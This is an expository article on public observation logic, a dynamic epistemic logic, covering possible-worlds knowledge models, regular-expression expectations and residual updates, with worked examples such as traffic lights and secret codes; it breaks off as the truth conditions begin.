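# Public observation logic: reasoning about what agents expect and observe

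## Background: knowledge as possible worlds, and observations as sequences

Public observation logic (POL) belongs to dynamic epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies how the knowledge of several agents changes when events happen around them. POL pairs each way the world might be with the set of event sequences that agents would expect to see if the world were that way. When agents observe an event, they drop the possibilities under which they would not have expected it. They then know whatever holds in all the remaining possibilities. POL was devised with secret codes, greetings and other situations in mind, where people learn from an action because they know the rule behind it.

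*Hidden Protocols* (van Ditmarsch, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013), the article that sets out the logic, opens with one such situation. Three women, Kate, Jane and Ann, are sitting at a café table in the 1950s. Kate is gay and wants to know whether either of the others is, without giving herself away to the wrong person. She says that she is musical and likes the voice of Kathleen Ferrier, a well-known contralto. Jane, who is gay, realises immediately that Kate is too. Ann just hears a remark about music. Interviews suggest that "musical" really was a code word for "gay" in Amsterdam at the time, and that hardly anyone except gay people knew this.

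Jane and Ann heard the same sentence, but Jane learned something about Kate from it because she knew a rule, roughly that gay women make this sort of remark and other women do not. If anyone might make the remark, it would not be evidence that Kate is gay. Such a rule is usually called a "protocol". *Epistemic modelling and protocol dynamics* (Wang 2010) uses the word for any procedural rule that governs what people or machines do. The problem is then to give an account of knowledge in which the same public action informs only people who know the protocol.

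### Knowledge as possible worlds

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, took its modern form in the 1950s and 1960s. Its standard treatment of knowledge goes back to a 1962 book by Jaakko Hintikka. In this treatment, someone who lacks information about a question must consider several ways things could be, and knowing something means that it is true in all of them.

To make this precise, fix a finite set of agents and a set of propositions, which are basic facts that can be true or false. An epistemic model $M = \langle S, \sim, V\rangle$ then has these parts:

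- $S$ is a non-empty set of possible worlds.
- $\sim$ gives each agent $i$ an equivalence relation $\sim_i$ on the worlds. If $s \sim_i t$, then agent $i$ cannot tell world $s$ from world $t$.
- $V$ gives each world the set of propositions that are true there.

Formulas start from the propositions and grow by means of "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and a knowledge operator $K_i$ for each agent. The notation $M,s \models \varphi$ means that the formula $\varphi$ is true at world $s$ of the model $M$. A proposition $p$ is true at $s$ when it is in $V(s)$, and "not" and "and" work as in ordinary logic. The clause for knowledge is

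$$M,s \models K_i\varphi \iff M,t \models \varphi \text{ for every world } t \text{ such that } s \sim_i t.$$

A weaker operator, $\hat{K}_i\varphi$, is short for $\neg K_i \neg\varphi$ and means that agent $i$ considers $\varphi$ possible. It is true when $\varphi$ holds in at least one world that $i$ cannot distinguish from the current one.

Let $g$ be the proposition that Kate is gay. Before Kate speaks in the café, the model has two worlds, $s$ where $g$ is true and $t$ where it is false. The actual world is $s$. The agents are Jane ($J$) and Ann ($A$); the model can leave Kate out because she knows whether $g$ is true. Neither Jane nor Ann can tell $s$ from $t$. The formula $K_J g$ is false at $s$ because Jane considers both worlds possible and $g$ is false at $t$. $K_A g$ is false at $s$ for the same reason.

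The formula $K_J \neg K_A g$, on the other hand, is true at $s$. In both worlds that Jane considers possible, Ann cannot rule out $t$, so Ann does not know $g$. Jane therefore knows that Ann does not know $g$. Two worlds and two relations are enough to determine what each woman knows about Kate, what each knows about the other's knowledge, and so on to any depth.

Now suppose that Jane can tell the two worlds apart and Ann still can't. At $s$, $K_J g$ is true and $K_A g$ is false, as in the café after the remark. But Jane knows at $s$ that Kate is gay and at $t$ that she is not, so Jane knows the answer in both of the worlds that Ann considers possible. The formula $K_A(K_J g \vee K_J \neg g)$ is therefore true (the sign $\vee$ means "or"), so Ann knows that Jane knows whether Kate is gay. In the story, Ann has no idea that Jane has found anything out. A faithful model needs more worlds,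 including some in which the remark was only about music and Jane is as ignorant as Ann. Getting those worlds in a principled way requires representing Ann's ignorance of the protocol as well as her ignorance about Kate.

The choice of an equivalence relation brings some assumptions about knowledge with it. Such a relation has three properties, and each of them corresponds to a principle about $K_i$:

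- It is reflexive, meaning that every world is related to itself. The actual world is therefore always among those the agent reckons with, and so whatever the agent knows is true: $K_i\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$.
- It is transitive, meaning that if $s \sim_i t$ and $t \sim_i u$, then $s \sim_i u$. An agent who knows $\varphi$ at $s$ also knows it at every world she can't tell from $s$, and so she knows that she knows it: $K_i\varphi \rightarrow K_iK_i\varphi$.
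- It is symmetric, meaning that if $s \sim_i t$, then $t \sim_i s$. Together with transitivity, this means that agents also know what they do not know: $\neg K_i\varphi \rightarrow K_i\neg K_i\varphi$.

Logicians call the resulting system S5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) describes its requirements on knowledge as very stringent, and it is reasonable to doubt that people meet them. Every model of this kind also idealises agents, whatever properties the relation has, because an agent who knows $\varphi$ and knows that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$ also knows $\psi$, however hard the inference is.

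The first property, reflexivity, fits the café example poorly. Ann is arguably not uncertain about what Kate meant. She takes the remark at face value, and if Kate is gay and the remark was a signal, Ann is wrong. A reflexive relation cannot represent this mistake, because the agent always considers the actual world possible. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a logic of belief, in which agents can be mistaken, would fit the story more naturally. They still build POL on equivalence relations, so in their formal model Ann wonders whether the remark has a double meaning and cannot tell.

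### Public announcements

An epistemic model describes what agents know at one moment. Describing how they learn also requires an operation that turns the model before an event into the model after it. The simplest such event is a public announcement, in which everyone hears and accepts a true statement, and it is common knowledge that they do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Jan Plaza published the first logic of such events in 1989. It is now called public announcement logic (PAL).

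PAL adds formulas of the form $[!\psi]\varphi$, which mean that $\varphi$ holds after a truthful announcement of $\psi$. To evaluate one, delete every world where $\psi$ is false. The worlds that remain keep their propositions, and each agent's relation stays as it was between them. Call the smaller model $M|_\psi$. Then

$$M,s \models [!\psi]\varphi \iff M,s \not\models \psi \ \text{ or } \ M|_\psi, s \models \varphi.$$

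The first alternative covers the case where $\psi$ is false at $s$. Nobody can truthfully announce $\psi$ there, so the formula is true by default.

In the earlier café model where neither woman knows about Kate, if Kate says outright that she is gay, this announcement of $g$ removes world $t$ and leaves only $s$. Jane and Ann now both know $g$. Ann also knows that Jane knows it, Jane knows that Ann knows that, and so on without end. Logicians call this common knowledge, and it is exactly what Kate wanted to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) includes the theorem that a basic fact always becomes common knowledge once somebody announces it.

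More complicated statements can become false when someone announces them. Suppose someone tells the table, "Kate is gay and Ann doesn't know it", which is $g \wedge \neg K_A g$. This is true at $s$ and false at $t$, so the update again leaves only $s$. In the new model Ann knows $g$ at $s$, so the statement is now false there. To work out the effect of an announcement, one therefore has to update the model and check what is true in it, rather than add the announced formula to a list of things that agents know.

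In PAL, the same announcement can leave two people with different knowledge. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two players each hold a card that is either red or white, and each sees only their own, so there are four possible worlds. If the first player truthfully says "I have a red card", this eliminates the two worlds in which that player's card is white. The second player now knows the color of both cards, while the first still doesn't know the color of the second player's card.

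The difference between the card players comes entirely from what they knew beforehand, since both understood the sentence in the same way. Jane and Ann, however, started with the same information about Kate but take her words to show different things. PAL cannot express this, because announcing $g$ means removing the worlds where $g$ is false for every agent at once. According to Wang, PAL treats the meaning of an announcement as fixed and shared by all the agents. To address this, he separates the utterance from its meaning and uses the protocol to connect them.

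### Sequences of actions

POL starts from a finite alphabet $\Sigma$ of actions, which are basic observable events. The letter $a$ might stand for a nod, a turn to the right, a green light or a spoken sentence. A letter has no meaning by itself. An observation is a finite sequence of letters, called a word in computer science, and all the agents see it.

Kate needed only one remark, but a single action often fits several protocols, so people have to wait and see what follows. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use European greeting customs as an example. In the Netherlands people often kiss three times on the cheek, left, right and left again, whereas elsewhere in Europe two kisses are usual. If $a$ stands for a kiss on the left cheek and $b$ for a kiss on the right, the Dutch greeting is the word $aba$ and the other is $ab$. An onlooker who has seen only $ab$ so far cannot tell whether the man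 greeting is what they call "Dutch-related", but can tell if another $a$ follows. The first kiss was also an $a$, but it didn't help the onlooker because both greetings start that way.

The words that an agent could expect may be infinitely many. Someone might expect any number of knocks followed by a shout, for instance. Since neither people nor computers can store an infinite list, POL describes sets of words by means of regular expressions, a notation from computer science. Every regular expression $\pi$ stands for a set of words, its language $L(\pi)$:

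- A single letter $a$ stands for the set containing just the one-letter word $a$.
- Sequence: $\pi\cdot\pi'$ stands for all words that consist of a word from $L(\pi)$ followed by a word from $L(\pi')$.
- Choice: $\pi+\pi'$ stands for all words that are in $L(\pi)$ or in $L(\pi')$.
- Repetition: $\pi^*$ stands for all words that one gets by stringing together any number of words from $L(\pi)$, including none.
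- The empty word $\varepsilon$ stands for the set whose only member is the word with no letters.
- The empty set $\emptyset$ stands for the set with no members.

So $(a+b)\cdot c$ has the language $\{ac, bc\}$. If $a$ is a knock and $b$ a shout, the expectation above is $a^*\cdot b$, with the language $\{b, ab, aab, \ldots\}$. *On verifying expectations and observations of intelligent agents* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) describes French traffic lights by the expression $(\textit{green}^*\cdot \textit{amber}\cdot \textit{red}^*)^*$. Each round has any number of greens, one amber and any number of reds, and there can be any number of rounds. The language of $\Sigma^*$ contains every word over the alphabet, so nothing will surprise an agent who expects $\Sigma^*$.

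The last two items on the list, $\varepsilon$ and $\emptyset$, are easy to confuse. An agent who expects $\varepsilon$ expects that nothing will happen, whereas no course of events fits $\emptyset$, not even an uneventful one. They also behave differently in sequences: $\varepsilon\cdot a$ has the same language as $a$, but the language of $\emptyset\cdot a$ has no words. In POL, the regular expression attached to each possible world must have at least one word in its language.

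Regular expressions cannot describe every set of words, and this limit carries over to POL. For example, no regular expression describes the set of words in which some number of $a$'s is followed by exactly the same number of $b$'s, since that would take unlimited counting. But regular expressions are easy for machines to handle. Stephen Kleene proved that a set of words has a regular expression exactly when some finite automaton recognises it. A finite automaton is a device with finitely many internal states that reads a word letter by letter and accepts or rejects it at the end.

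### Where the idea came from

The idea that a message gets its meaning from a protocol predates POL. Wang and the later authors credit Rohit Parikh and R. Ramanujam, who in 2003 proposed a semantics in which the meaning of a message lies in its effect on what agents know. That effect depends on the protocol in use, so on their account the meaning does too.

Wang brought the protocol into the logical language itself. In his thesis, knowing a protocol can mean either knowing what to do or knowing what other people's actions mean. He illustrates the second meaning with an example from business. A Chinese speaker who wants to refuse avoids the word "no" and says "we will see", which a Western listener takes to mean that the matter is still open. Wang writes the Chinese protocol as $?p_{no}\cdot a$, where $p_{no}$ is the proposition that the answer is no, $a$ is the utterance, and $?p_{no}$ is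 a test that lets the speaker go on only if the proposition is true. Hearing $a$ gives the listener no information until someone announces the protocol to him. He can then conclude from hearing $a$ that the answer is no.

In this framework, agents learn a protocol when someone announces it publicly. Wang (2011) continued this work in *Reasoning about Protocol Change and Knowledge*. As van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out, both works treat the protocol as common knowledge. That assumption suits the negotiator example but not the café example, where the plan depends on Ann not knowing the code.

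The next step was to drop that assumption. A 2009 paper by Johan van Benthem, Jelle Gerbrandy, Tomohiro Hoshi and Eric Pacuit had already let the protocol vary from one possible world to another, so that agents could be unsure which protocol was in force. *Hidden protocols* (van Ditmarsch, Ghosh and colleagues, 2011), a paper for a conference on rationality and knowledge in Groningen, studied protocols that not everyone knows. The extended version, published under the same title by van Ditmarsch and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2014, combines the 2009 idea with Wang's way of matching observations against expectations, and is the standard presentation of POL. It also adds actions that change the facts and a long application to a puzzle about a hundred prisoners and a lightbulb. It does not cover how people come to agree on a protocol, and instead treats protocols as "given by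 nature".

The article also left open the computational complexity of two problems for POL. Model checking is deciding whether a formula is true at a given world of a given finite model, and Chakraborty and colleagues determined its complexity in 2022. Satisfiability is deciding whether a formula is true at some world of some model. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues studied it for restricted versions of the language in *On simple expectations and observations of intelligent agents* (2023), and Ghosh, Ghosh and Schwarzentruber determined its complexity for the full logic in *Reasoning About Knowledge on Regular Expressions is 2EXPTIME-complete* (2025).

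### Complexity classes

Results of this kind place a problem in a complexity class, which is a set of problems a computer can solve within a certain limit on time or memory. The limit depends on the length $n$ of the input. A polynomial limit grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

- P: a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time.
- NP: a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, although finding one may take much longer.
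- PSPACE: a computer can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME: a computer can solve the problem in exponential time, meaning at most $2^{p(n)}$ steps for some polynomial $p$.
- NEXPTIME: a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution itself may be exponentially long.
- 2EXPTIME: a computer can solve the problem in doubly exponential time, at most $2^{2^{p(n)}}$ steps.

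Each class on the list contains all the ones before it, so membership in a class sets only an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. A problem in PSPACE may turn out to be easy. Completeness adds a lower limit. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it quickly, normally in polynomial time. A fast method for a complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class. Computer scientists have proved that some problems in 2EXPTIME lie outside EXPTIME, so no algorithm can solve a 2EXPTIME-complete problem in single-exponential time on all inputs.

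## Building a model of expectations and updating it

POL represents what agents may observe by adding a function $Exp$ to an epistemic model. The resulting expectation model $M = \langle S, \sim, V, Exp\rangle$ keeps the worlds, relations and facts of the epistemic model, and $Exp$ gives each world $s$ an observation expression $Exp(s)$ with a non-empty language. The words in $L(Exp(s))$ are the sequences of events that agents could observe if $s$ were the actual world.

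### Setting up the model

Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate the definition with a driver going from Switzerland to France who tries to tell from the traffic lights whether she has crossed the border. Modeling her situation takes four steps.

1. Choose the alphabet. Here it has the letters $g$ (green), $a$ (amber) and $r$ (red). A light that stays green for a while counts as several $g$'s in a row.
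2. List the worlds. There are two: $s$, where the proposition $f$ ("the driver is in France") is true, and $t$, where it is false.
3. Link the worlds for each agent. The driver, $T$, is the only agent. She cannot tell the two worlds apart, so $s \sim_T t$.
4. Assign an expression to each world. Leaving out the dots for sequence, $Exp(s) = (g^*ar^*)^*$ and $Exp(t) = (g^*ar^*a)^*$.

After a red light, the expression $s$ allows a new round to begin immediately, whereas $t$ requires another amber first.

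The alphabet needs some care, because agents can't learn from anything that has no letter. In the greeting example, Dutch-related men kiss three times ($aba$) and others twice ($ab$). An onlooker who has seen $ab$ learns nothing when no third kiss comes, because stopping is not an action in the model. To let him learn from it, one could add a letter $c$ for stepping back and change the expressions to $abac$ and $abc$. An onlooker who observes $abc$ then knows that the man is not Dutch-related.

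Two worlds can agree on every fact but have different expressions, so the list of worlds may need to include both. Models of secret codes depend on such pairs.

### The update

Suppose the agents observe a word $w$. Some of the words in $L(Exp(s))$ may begin with $w$, and what remains of these words after $w$ is what the agents can still expect in $s$. This is the residual $\pi\backslash w$ of an expression $\pi$, with the language

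$$L(\pi\backslash w) = \{v \mid wv \in L(\pi)\}.$$

In the original greeting model, $aba\backslash ab = a$, because one more kiss is due, and $ab\backslash ab = \varepsilon$, because the greeting is complete. But $ab\backslash aba = \emptyset$, since no word in the language of $ab$ begins with $aba$.

The residual is non-empty exactly when $w$ is the beginning of some word in $L(\pi)$. These beginnings form the prefix set of $\pi$. For $\pi = ab$, the prefix set is $\{\varepsilon, a, ab\}$.

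Observing $w$ turns the model $M$ into an updated model $M|_w = \langle S', \sim', V', Exp'\rangle$, where:

- $S'$ contains the worlds $s$ in $S$ for which $L(Exp(s)\backslash w)$ is non-empty.
- $\sim'_i$ links two worlds in $S'$ exactly when $\sim_i$ did.
- $V'(s) = V(s)$, so the facts at each surviving world stay the same.
- $Exp'(s) = Exp(s)\backslash w$.

A world whose residual is $\varepsilon$ survives, because its language still has one word, the empty one. It disappears if anything more happens.

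The fourth clause lets us update the model repeatedly. Since $\pi\backslash wv = (\pi\backslash w)\backslash v$, observing $w$ and then $v$ gives the same model as observing $wv$, so we can process an observation one letter at a time. A removed world never returns, because if an observation doesn't fit an expression, no extension of it does.

In his doctoral thesis, *Complexity Study of Knowledge and Public Observation*, Ghosh (2024) points out that this approach assumes that agents never forget what they have learned and that they share a clock, so they all know how many steps have passed.

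The requirement that every world expect at least one word also ensures that $M|_\varepsilon$ is always the same as $M$. Ghosh and colleagues leave this requirement out of their 2025 definition. Without it, a model could initially contain a world with the expression $\emptyset$. Updating with the empty word would delete that world, so agents might learn something even though nothing had happened.

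### Computing a residual

A residual is defined as a set of words, but updating a model requires an expression for that set. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use rules, published by Janusz Brzozowski in 1964, that remove one letter at a time from the front of an expression.

They need an auxiliary function $o$, which records whether an expression allows the empty word. If $\varepsilon$ is in $L(\pi)$, then $o(\pi) = \varepsilon$, and otherwise $o(\pi) = \emptyset$. One can compute it from the parts of the expression, with $\tau$ standing for a second expression:

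$$
\begin{aligned}
o(\varepsilon) &= \varepsilon \\
o(\emptyset) &= o(a) = \emptyset \\
o(\pi + \tau) &= o(\pi) + o(\tau) \\
o(\pi\cdot\tau) &= o(\pi)\cdot o(\tau) \\
o(\pi^*) &= \varepsilon
\end{aligned}
$$

The rules for the residual by a letter $a$ are then as follows, where $b$ is any letter other than $a$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
a\backslash a &= \varepsilon \\
b\backslash a &= \varepsilon\backslash a = \emptyset\backslash a = \emptyset \\
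(\pi+\tau)\backslash a &= \pi\backslash a + \tau\backslash a \\
(\pi\cdot\tau)\backslash a &= (\pi\backslash a)\cdot\tau + o(\pi)\cdot(\tau\backslash a) \\
\pi^*\backslash a &= (\pi\backslash a)\cdot\pi^*
\end{aligned}
$$

Three simplifications keep the results short: $\varepsilon\cdot\pi = \pi$, $\emptyset\cdot\pi = \emptyset$ and $\emptyset + \pi = \pi$.

The rule for sequences has two parts because the observed letter can come from either component. Normally it comes from the first. If the first component can be empty, however, the letter may already belong to the second, and the factor $o(\pi)$ lets this case in only when it is possible. Take the expectation of any number of knocks followed by a shout, $a^*\cdot b$. When the shout comes right away,

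$$(a^*\cdot b)\backslash b = (a^*\backslash b)\cdot b + o(a^*)\cdot(b\backslash b) = \emptyset\cdot b + \varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon = \varepsilon.$$

Without the second part the result would be $\emptyset$, and the update would delete a world where an immediate shout is perfectly normal.

In the rule for repetition, the letter must come from the first nonempty round. The agents then expect the rest of that round, followed by any number of further rounds. For instance, $\Sigma^*\backslash a = \Sigma^*$, so a world where anything may happen survives every observation with its expression unchanged.

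As Chakraborty and colleagues explain, computers can avoid rewriting expressions by building a finite automaton for $\pi$ once and recording which states the automaton could be in after reading $w$. The same automaton, started from those states, represents $\pi\backslash w$.

### The traffic lights

Write $F$ for the French expression $(g^*ar^*)^*$ and $E$ for the expression elsewhere, $(g^*ar^*a)^*$. Suppose the driver first sees green. For a single French round, the sequence rule gives

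$$(g^*ar^*)\backslash g = (g^*\backslash g)\cdot ar^* + o(g^*)\cdot(ar^*\backslash g) = g^*ar^* + \varepsilon\cdot\emptyset = g^*ar^*.$$

By the rule for repetition, $F\backslash g = g^*ar^*F$, so the driver expects the rest of this round and then any number of further rounds. If amber comes next, it is the one $a$ that the round requires, and $F\backslash ga = r^*F$. A red light after that leaves the expectation unchanged, $F\backslash gar = r^*F$, because $r^*$ allows any number of reds.

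The steps for $E$ are the same except that each round ends with another amber, so $E\backslash g = g^*ar^*aE$ and $E\backslash ga = E\backslash gar = r^*aE$. Neither residual is empty after green, amber and red, so both worlds remain and the driver still doesn't know where she is.

If the next light is green, the residuals are

$$
\begin{aligned}
(r^*F)\backslash g &= (r^*\backslash g)\cdot F + o(r^*)\cdot(F\backslash g) = g^*ar^*F, \\
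(r^*aE)\backslash g &= ((r^*a)\backslash g)\cdot E + o(r^*a)\cdot(E\backslash g) = \emptyset.
\end{aligned}
$$

The difference comes from $o$. Since $r^*$ can be empty, a new French round may begin, but $r^*a$ cannot be empty, so anywhere else the driver would have to see amber first. The update deletes $t$, so she knows she is in France.

The table gives the residuals for this observation and several others.

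| Observed | Residual in France | Residual elsewhere | Surviving worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | $g^*ar^*F$ | $g^*ar^*aE$ | $s, t$ |
| $ga$ | $r^*F$ | $r^*aE$ | $s, t$ |
| $gag$ | $g^*ar^*F$ | $\emptyset$ | $s$ |
| $gar$ | $r^*F$ | $r^*aE$ | $s, t$ |
| $garg$ | $g^*ar^*F$ | $\emptyset$ | $s$ |
| $garga$ | $r^*F$ | $\emptyset$ | $s$ |
| $gara$ | $r^*F$ | $E$ | $s, t$ |
| $garaga$ | $r^*F$ | $r^*aE$ | $s, t$ |

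Chakraborty and colleagues use $garga$ to illustrate an update, and their result agrees with the table. The last $a$ is unnecessary because $garg$ already removes $t$. If the first round has no red, just three lights are enough, because after $gag$ the driver knows that she is in France.

The last row of the table differs from the paper, which gives the residual of $(g^*ar^*a)^*$ by $garaga$ as $r^*(g^*ar^*a)^*$, whereas the rules give $r^*a(g^*ar^*a)^*$. The printed expression is wrong because its language contains the empty word, which would make $garaga$ a complete word of $E$. But $garaga$ consists of one full round, $gara$, and the start of another, $ga$, which still lacks its second amber. The missing $a$ doesn't affect whether $t$ survives, but it would affect later updates, because the printed residual allows a green light immediately after $garaga$.

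In this model the driver can never find out that she is *not* in France, although the paper's introduction also suggests that she could do so by observing the other pattern. Each round of $E$ consists of a French round, $g^*ar^*$, followed by a lone amber, and a lone amber is itself a French round with no greens and no reds. Every word that is normal elsewhere is therefore normal in France too, so nothing she could see in Switzerland would remove the French world.

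This happens because the numbers of greens and reds can be zero. If each round must have at least one green and one red, the expressions become $(gg^*arr^*)^*$ for France and $(gg^*arr^*a)^*$ elsewhere. After $gar$, a green light is possible only in France and an amber only elsewhere, so a green or amber fourth light settles the question.

In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a surveillance drone hovers near the border between two hostile territories and has to work out which one it is over from the trees below. It expects to see $(s^*p^*cf^*)^*$ in the first territory and $(s^*p^*lf^*)^*$ in the second, where the letters stand for spruce ($s$), pine ($p$), cedar ($c$), fir ($f$) and larch ($l$). Spruces and pines don't help the drone decide, because it expects them in both territories. It can rule out the second territory once it sees a cedar, or the first once it sees a larch.

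### Expectations belong to worlds

$Exp$ takes a world as its argument, not an agent, though this is easy to miss when there is only one agent. What an agent expects depends on all the worlds she considers possible. At $s$, agent $i$ considers a word possible if it is in $L(Exp(t))$ for some $t$ with $s \sim_i t$. Agents have different expectations only if their relations differ.

Chakraborty and colleagues give an example with a secret code. A sender and a receiver have agreed that the sender will transmit the message $m$ if a decision has been made and $m'$ if it hasn't. An attacker can read the messages but doesn't know about the agreement. When $m$ arrives, the receiver should learn that the decision has been made, but the attacker should not.

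The obvious model has two worlds, one where the decision $d$ is true and the expression is $m$, and one where $d$ is false and the expression is $m'$. Neither the receiver $R$ nor the attacker $A$ can tell them apart. Observing $m$ deletes the second world, so both learn $d$. Changing which worlds $R$ and $A$ can tell apart doesn't keep $d$ from the attacker, because as long as every world follows the code, observing $m$ deletes every world where $d$ is false.

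The attacker needs worlds without the code, where either message might come whatever the sender has decided. There are then four worlds:

| World | Is $d$ true? | Expression | Residual after $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | yes | $m$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| $t$ | no | $m'$ | $\emptyset$ |
| $u$ | yes | $m + m'$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| $v$ | no | $m + m'$ | $\varepsilon$ |

The receiver knows whether the code is in use but not whether $d$ is true, so $\sim_R$ links $s$ with $t$ and $u$ with $v$. The attacker knows neither, so $\sim_A$ links all four worlds. The actual world is $s$.

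Before the message arrives, both listeners think it could be $m$ or $m'$. The receiver has an advantage because the message depends on the decision in every world he considers possible. When $m$ arrives, the update deletes $t$. At $s$, the receiver now considers only $s$ possible, so he knows $d$. The attacker still considers $s$, $u$ and $v$ possible, and $d$ is false at $v$, so she doesn't know $d$.

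The model must include $u$, even though $v$ alone keeps the attacker from knowing $d$. Without $u$, the receiver would have nothing to confuse with $v$, so at $v$ he would know that $d$ is false. The attacker would then know that the receiver knows whether the decision has been made. With $u$ in the model, she considers it possible that the message has told him nothing.

Chakraborty and colleagues draw this model, though their figure does not show every link. It has links for both listeners between $s$ and $t$ and between $u$ and $v$, and links for the attacker alone between $s$ and $u$ and between $t$ and $v$. There is no line from $s$ to $v$, but the attacker's relation has to be transitive, so that link exists too. The example depends on it. If the drawn lines were the only links, then after $m$ the attacker at $s$ would consider only $s$ and $u$ possible. The decision has been made in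 both, so she would know that it had been made.

The café conversation has the same structure, with Jane as the receiver, Ann as the attacker and Kate's remark in place of $m$. Unlike the model with two worlds, the model with four shows that Ann doesn't know, after the remark, whether Jane has learned anything.

In another story from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, the outsider knows that someone else has understood. Carl mentions that he spent a crazy Valentine's night at the pub with Mike and Sara. Alice, who is in love with Mike, asks what happened. Carl winks at his old friend Ben and answers, "Nothing." Ben knows Carl well enough to see that this is true. Alice notices the wink and wonders whether Carl means the opposite.

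Let $p$ be the proposition that something happened, and let $Y$ and $N$ be the answers yes and no. There are again four worlds. In two of them Carl answers truthfully, so the expression is $Y$ where $p$ is true and $N$ where it is false. In the other two the answers are inverted. Ben, unlike Alice, can tell the truthful pair from the inverted pair. The answer $N$ leaves one world from each pair, a truthful one where $p$ is false and an inverted one where $p$ is true. Alice doesn't know which is actual, but she knows that Ben knows whether $p$ is true, because he knows it in both worlds.

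The two models have the same number of worlds and similar relations, but the expressions in the worlds without the normal code differ, so Alice and the attacker know different things about the other listener. The attacker considers it possible that the messages mean nothing, whereas Alice thinks that Carl's answer must mean something to Ben.

An extra world can also represent one agent's special knowledge of a machine. In their 2023 paper, Chakraborty and colleagues describe two children, Alice and Bob, watching a robot vacuum cleaner. It moves up and right to dispose of debris, or down and left to reach its power source. Alice knows that a glitch can cause a wrong move on the way to the disposal area, but Bob doesn't. The robot is heading for the power source and moves one step left. Bob concludes that it needs power, while Alice thinks it may still be going to the disposal area.

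To get this result, the model includes a world $u$ where the robot is on its way to the disposal area but may make a mistake, and links $u$ to the actual world for Alice only. Bob can't tell the actual world from one where the robot heads for the disposal area without error, so linking $u$ to either for him would link it to both. Since he has neither link, he would know in $u$ from the start where the robot was going, unless there are other worlds he confuses with $u$. Being unaware of a glitch shouldn't give him that knowledge, but the example still works because $u$ is not the actual world.

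### When the model does not fit the events

An update deletes worlds according to their expressions, so if an expression leaves out something that can happen, the update may delete the actual world. The traffic-light model has this fault because its expressions describe the lights from the start of a round, but a driver may arrive at any moment.

Suppose she is still in Switzerland and reaches a crossing during the second amber. She sees amber and then green. The residuals are

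$$F\backslash ag = g^*ar^*F \qquad\text{and}\qquad E\backslash ag = \emptyset.$$

The update removes the world she is in and leaves the French one, so an agent who trusted the model would conclude that she was in France. The principle that whatever an agent knows is true still holds at every world of the updated model, but it does not prevent this mistake, because the actual world is no longer in the model.

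If she arrives at a red light instead, both worlds disappear, because no word in $L(F)$ or $L(E)$ begins with $r$. An epistemic model must have at least one world, so the result is not a model. The truth conditions of POL avoid this problem by considering, at each world, only the observations that the world allows. But they don't specify what the driver believes after seeing red.

Theories of belief revision typically rank possibilities by plausibility, so that agents can fall back on others when the most plausible ones are ruled out. POL has no such ranking and no way to bring back a deleted world, so the modeler has to allow for surprises in advance.

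For the traffic lights, we can do this by letting the observation begin in the middle of a round. The French expression becomes $r^*F$ and the other becomes $E + r^*aE$. Both worlds now remain after a first red light. Both also remain after $ag$, which no longer misleads the driver in Switzerland. Observing $gag$ still removes the second world, as does observing $rg$, because outside France amber must come between red and green.

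Another way is to build a limited tolerance for error into an expression. In their 2022 paper, Chakraborty and colleagues do this for a farming drone that moves up and right in search of water but may take one wrong step:

$$(\textit{right}+\textit{up})^*\cdot(\textit{down}+\textit{left}+\varepsilon)\cdot(\textit{right}+\textit{up})^*.$$

After a first step to the left, the residual is $(\textit{right}+\textit{up})^*$. The world survives, but a second wrong step would delete it.

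One could go further and add worlds with the expression $\Sigma^*$, which survive any sequence of observations, but the agents would then learn less. If the driver always considers possible a world outside France where the lights may do anything, she cannot learn from any sequence of lights that she is in France. The attacker is in a similar position, since $u$ and $v$ allow either message. Agents gain knowledge in POL only to the extent that the model rules things out, and the model may be wrong about anything it rules out.

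No choice of expressions can represent an action that some agents fail to notice. Every observation updates the same model for all agents, and because they share a clock, none of them can miss a step. In the four-world model, for example, the attacker doesn't know what a message means, but she still sees it.

Ghosh gives an example that calls for a different tool, the action model of dynamic epistemic logic. Three players, $A$, $B$ and $C$, each hold one of the cards 1, 2 and 3 and see only their own. $B$ tells $A$ which card he holds, and $C$ doesn't hear what he says. The action model contains three possible events, one for each card that $B$ might name, and each can occur only if $B$ holds that card. Only $A$ and $B$ can tell the events apart.

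Combining the action model with the six possible deals gives six new worlds, each pairing a deal with the event that fits it. Two of these worlds are indistinguishable to an agent only if the agent could distinguish neither their deals nor their events. $A$ can tell the events apart, so he now knows the whole deal, while $C$ still doesn't know who holds which of the other two cards. All six deals remain in the model, and the update has removed only $A$'s links between them. An update by observation cannot remove these links while keeping all six deals, because it keeps every link between the remaining worlds.

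In Ghosh's example, $C$ at least knows that $B$ has told $A$ something, because $B$ does so in all three events. Some applications require more secrecy. Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale (2026), in *Consistent update synthesis via privatized beliefs*, study communication in distributed systems, where processes should be able to exchange private information without others detecting it. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues both left for future work observations that only some agents can make.

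## Stating questions about knowledge after an observation

An update gives the effect of one particular observation, but questions often concern many possible observations at once, such as whether anything a listener could hear would reveal a secret. POL has formulas for both cases.

### The language and its truth conditions

POL adds one operator to the language of epistemic logic. For every formula $\varphi$ and observation expression $\pi$, the formula $[\pi]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after every observation in $L(\pi)$ that can occur. The formula $\langle\pi\rangle\varphi$, short for $\neg[\pi]\neg\varphi$, means that $\varphi$ holds after at least one observation in $L(\pi)$ that can occur. The language also includes $\top$, which is always true, and its negation $\bot$, which is always false.

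Write $Pre(\pi)$ for the prefix set of $\pi$. The truth conditions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
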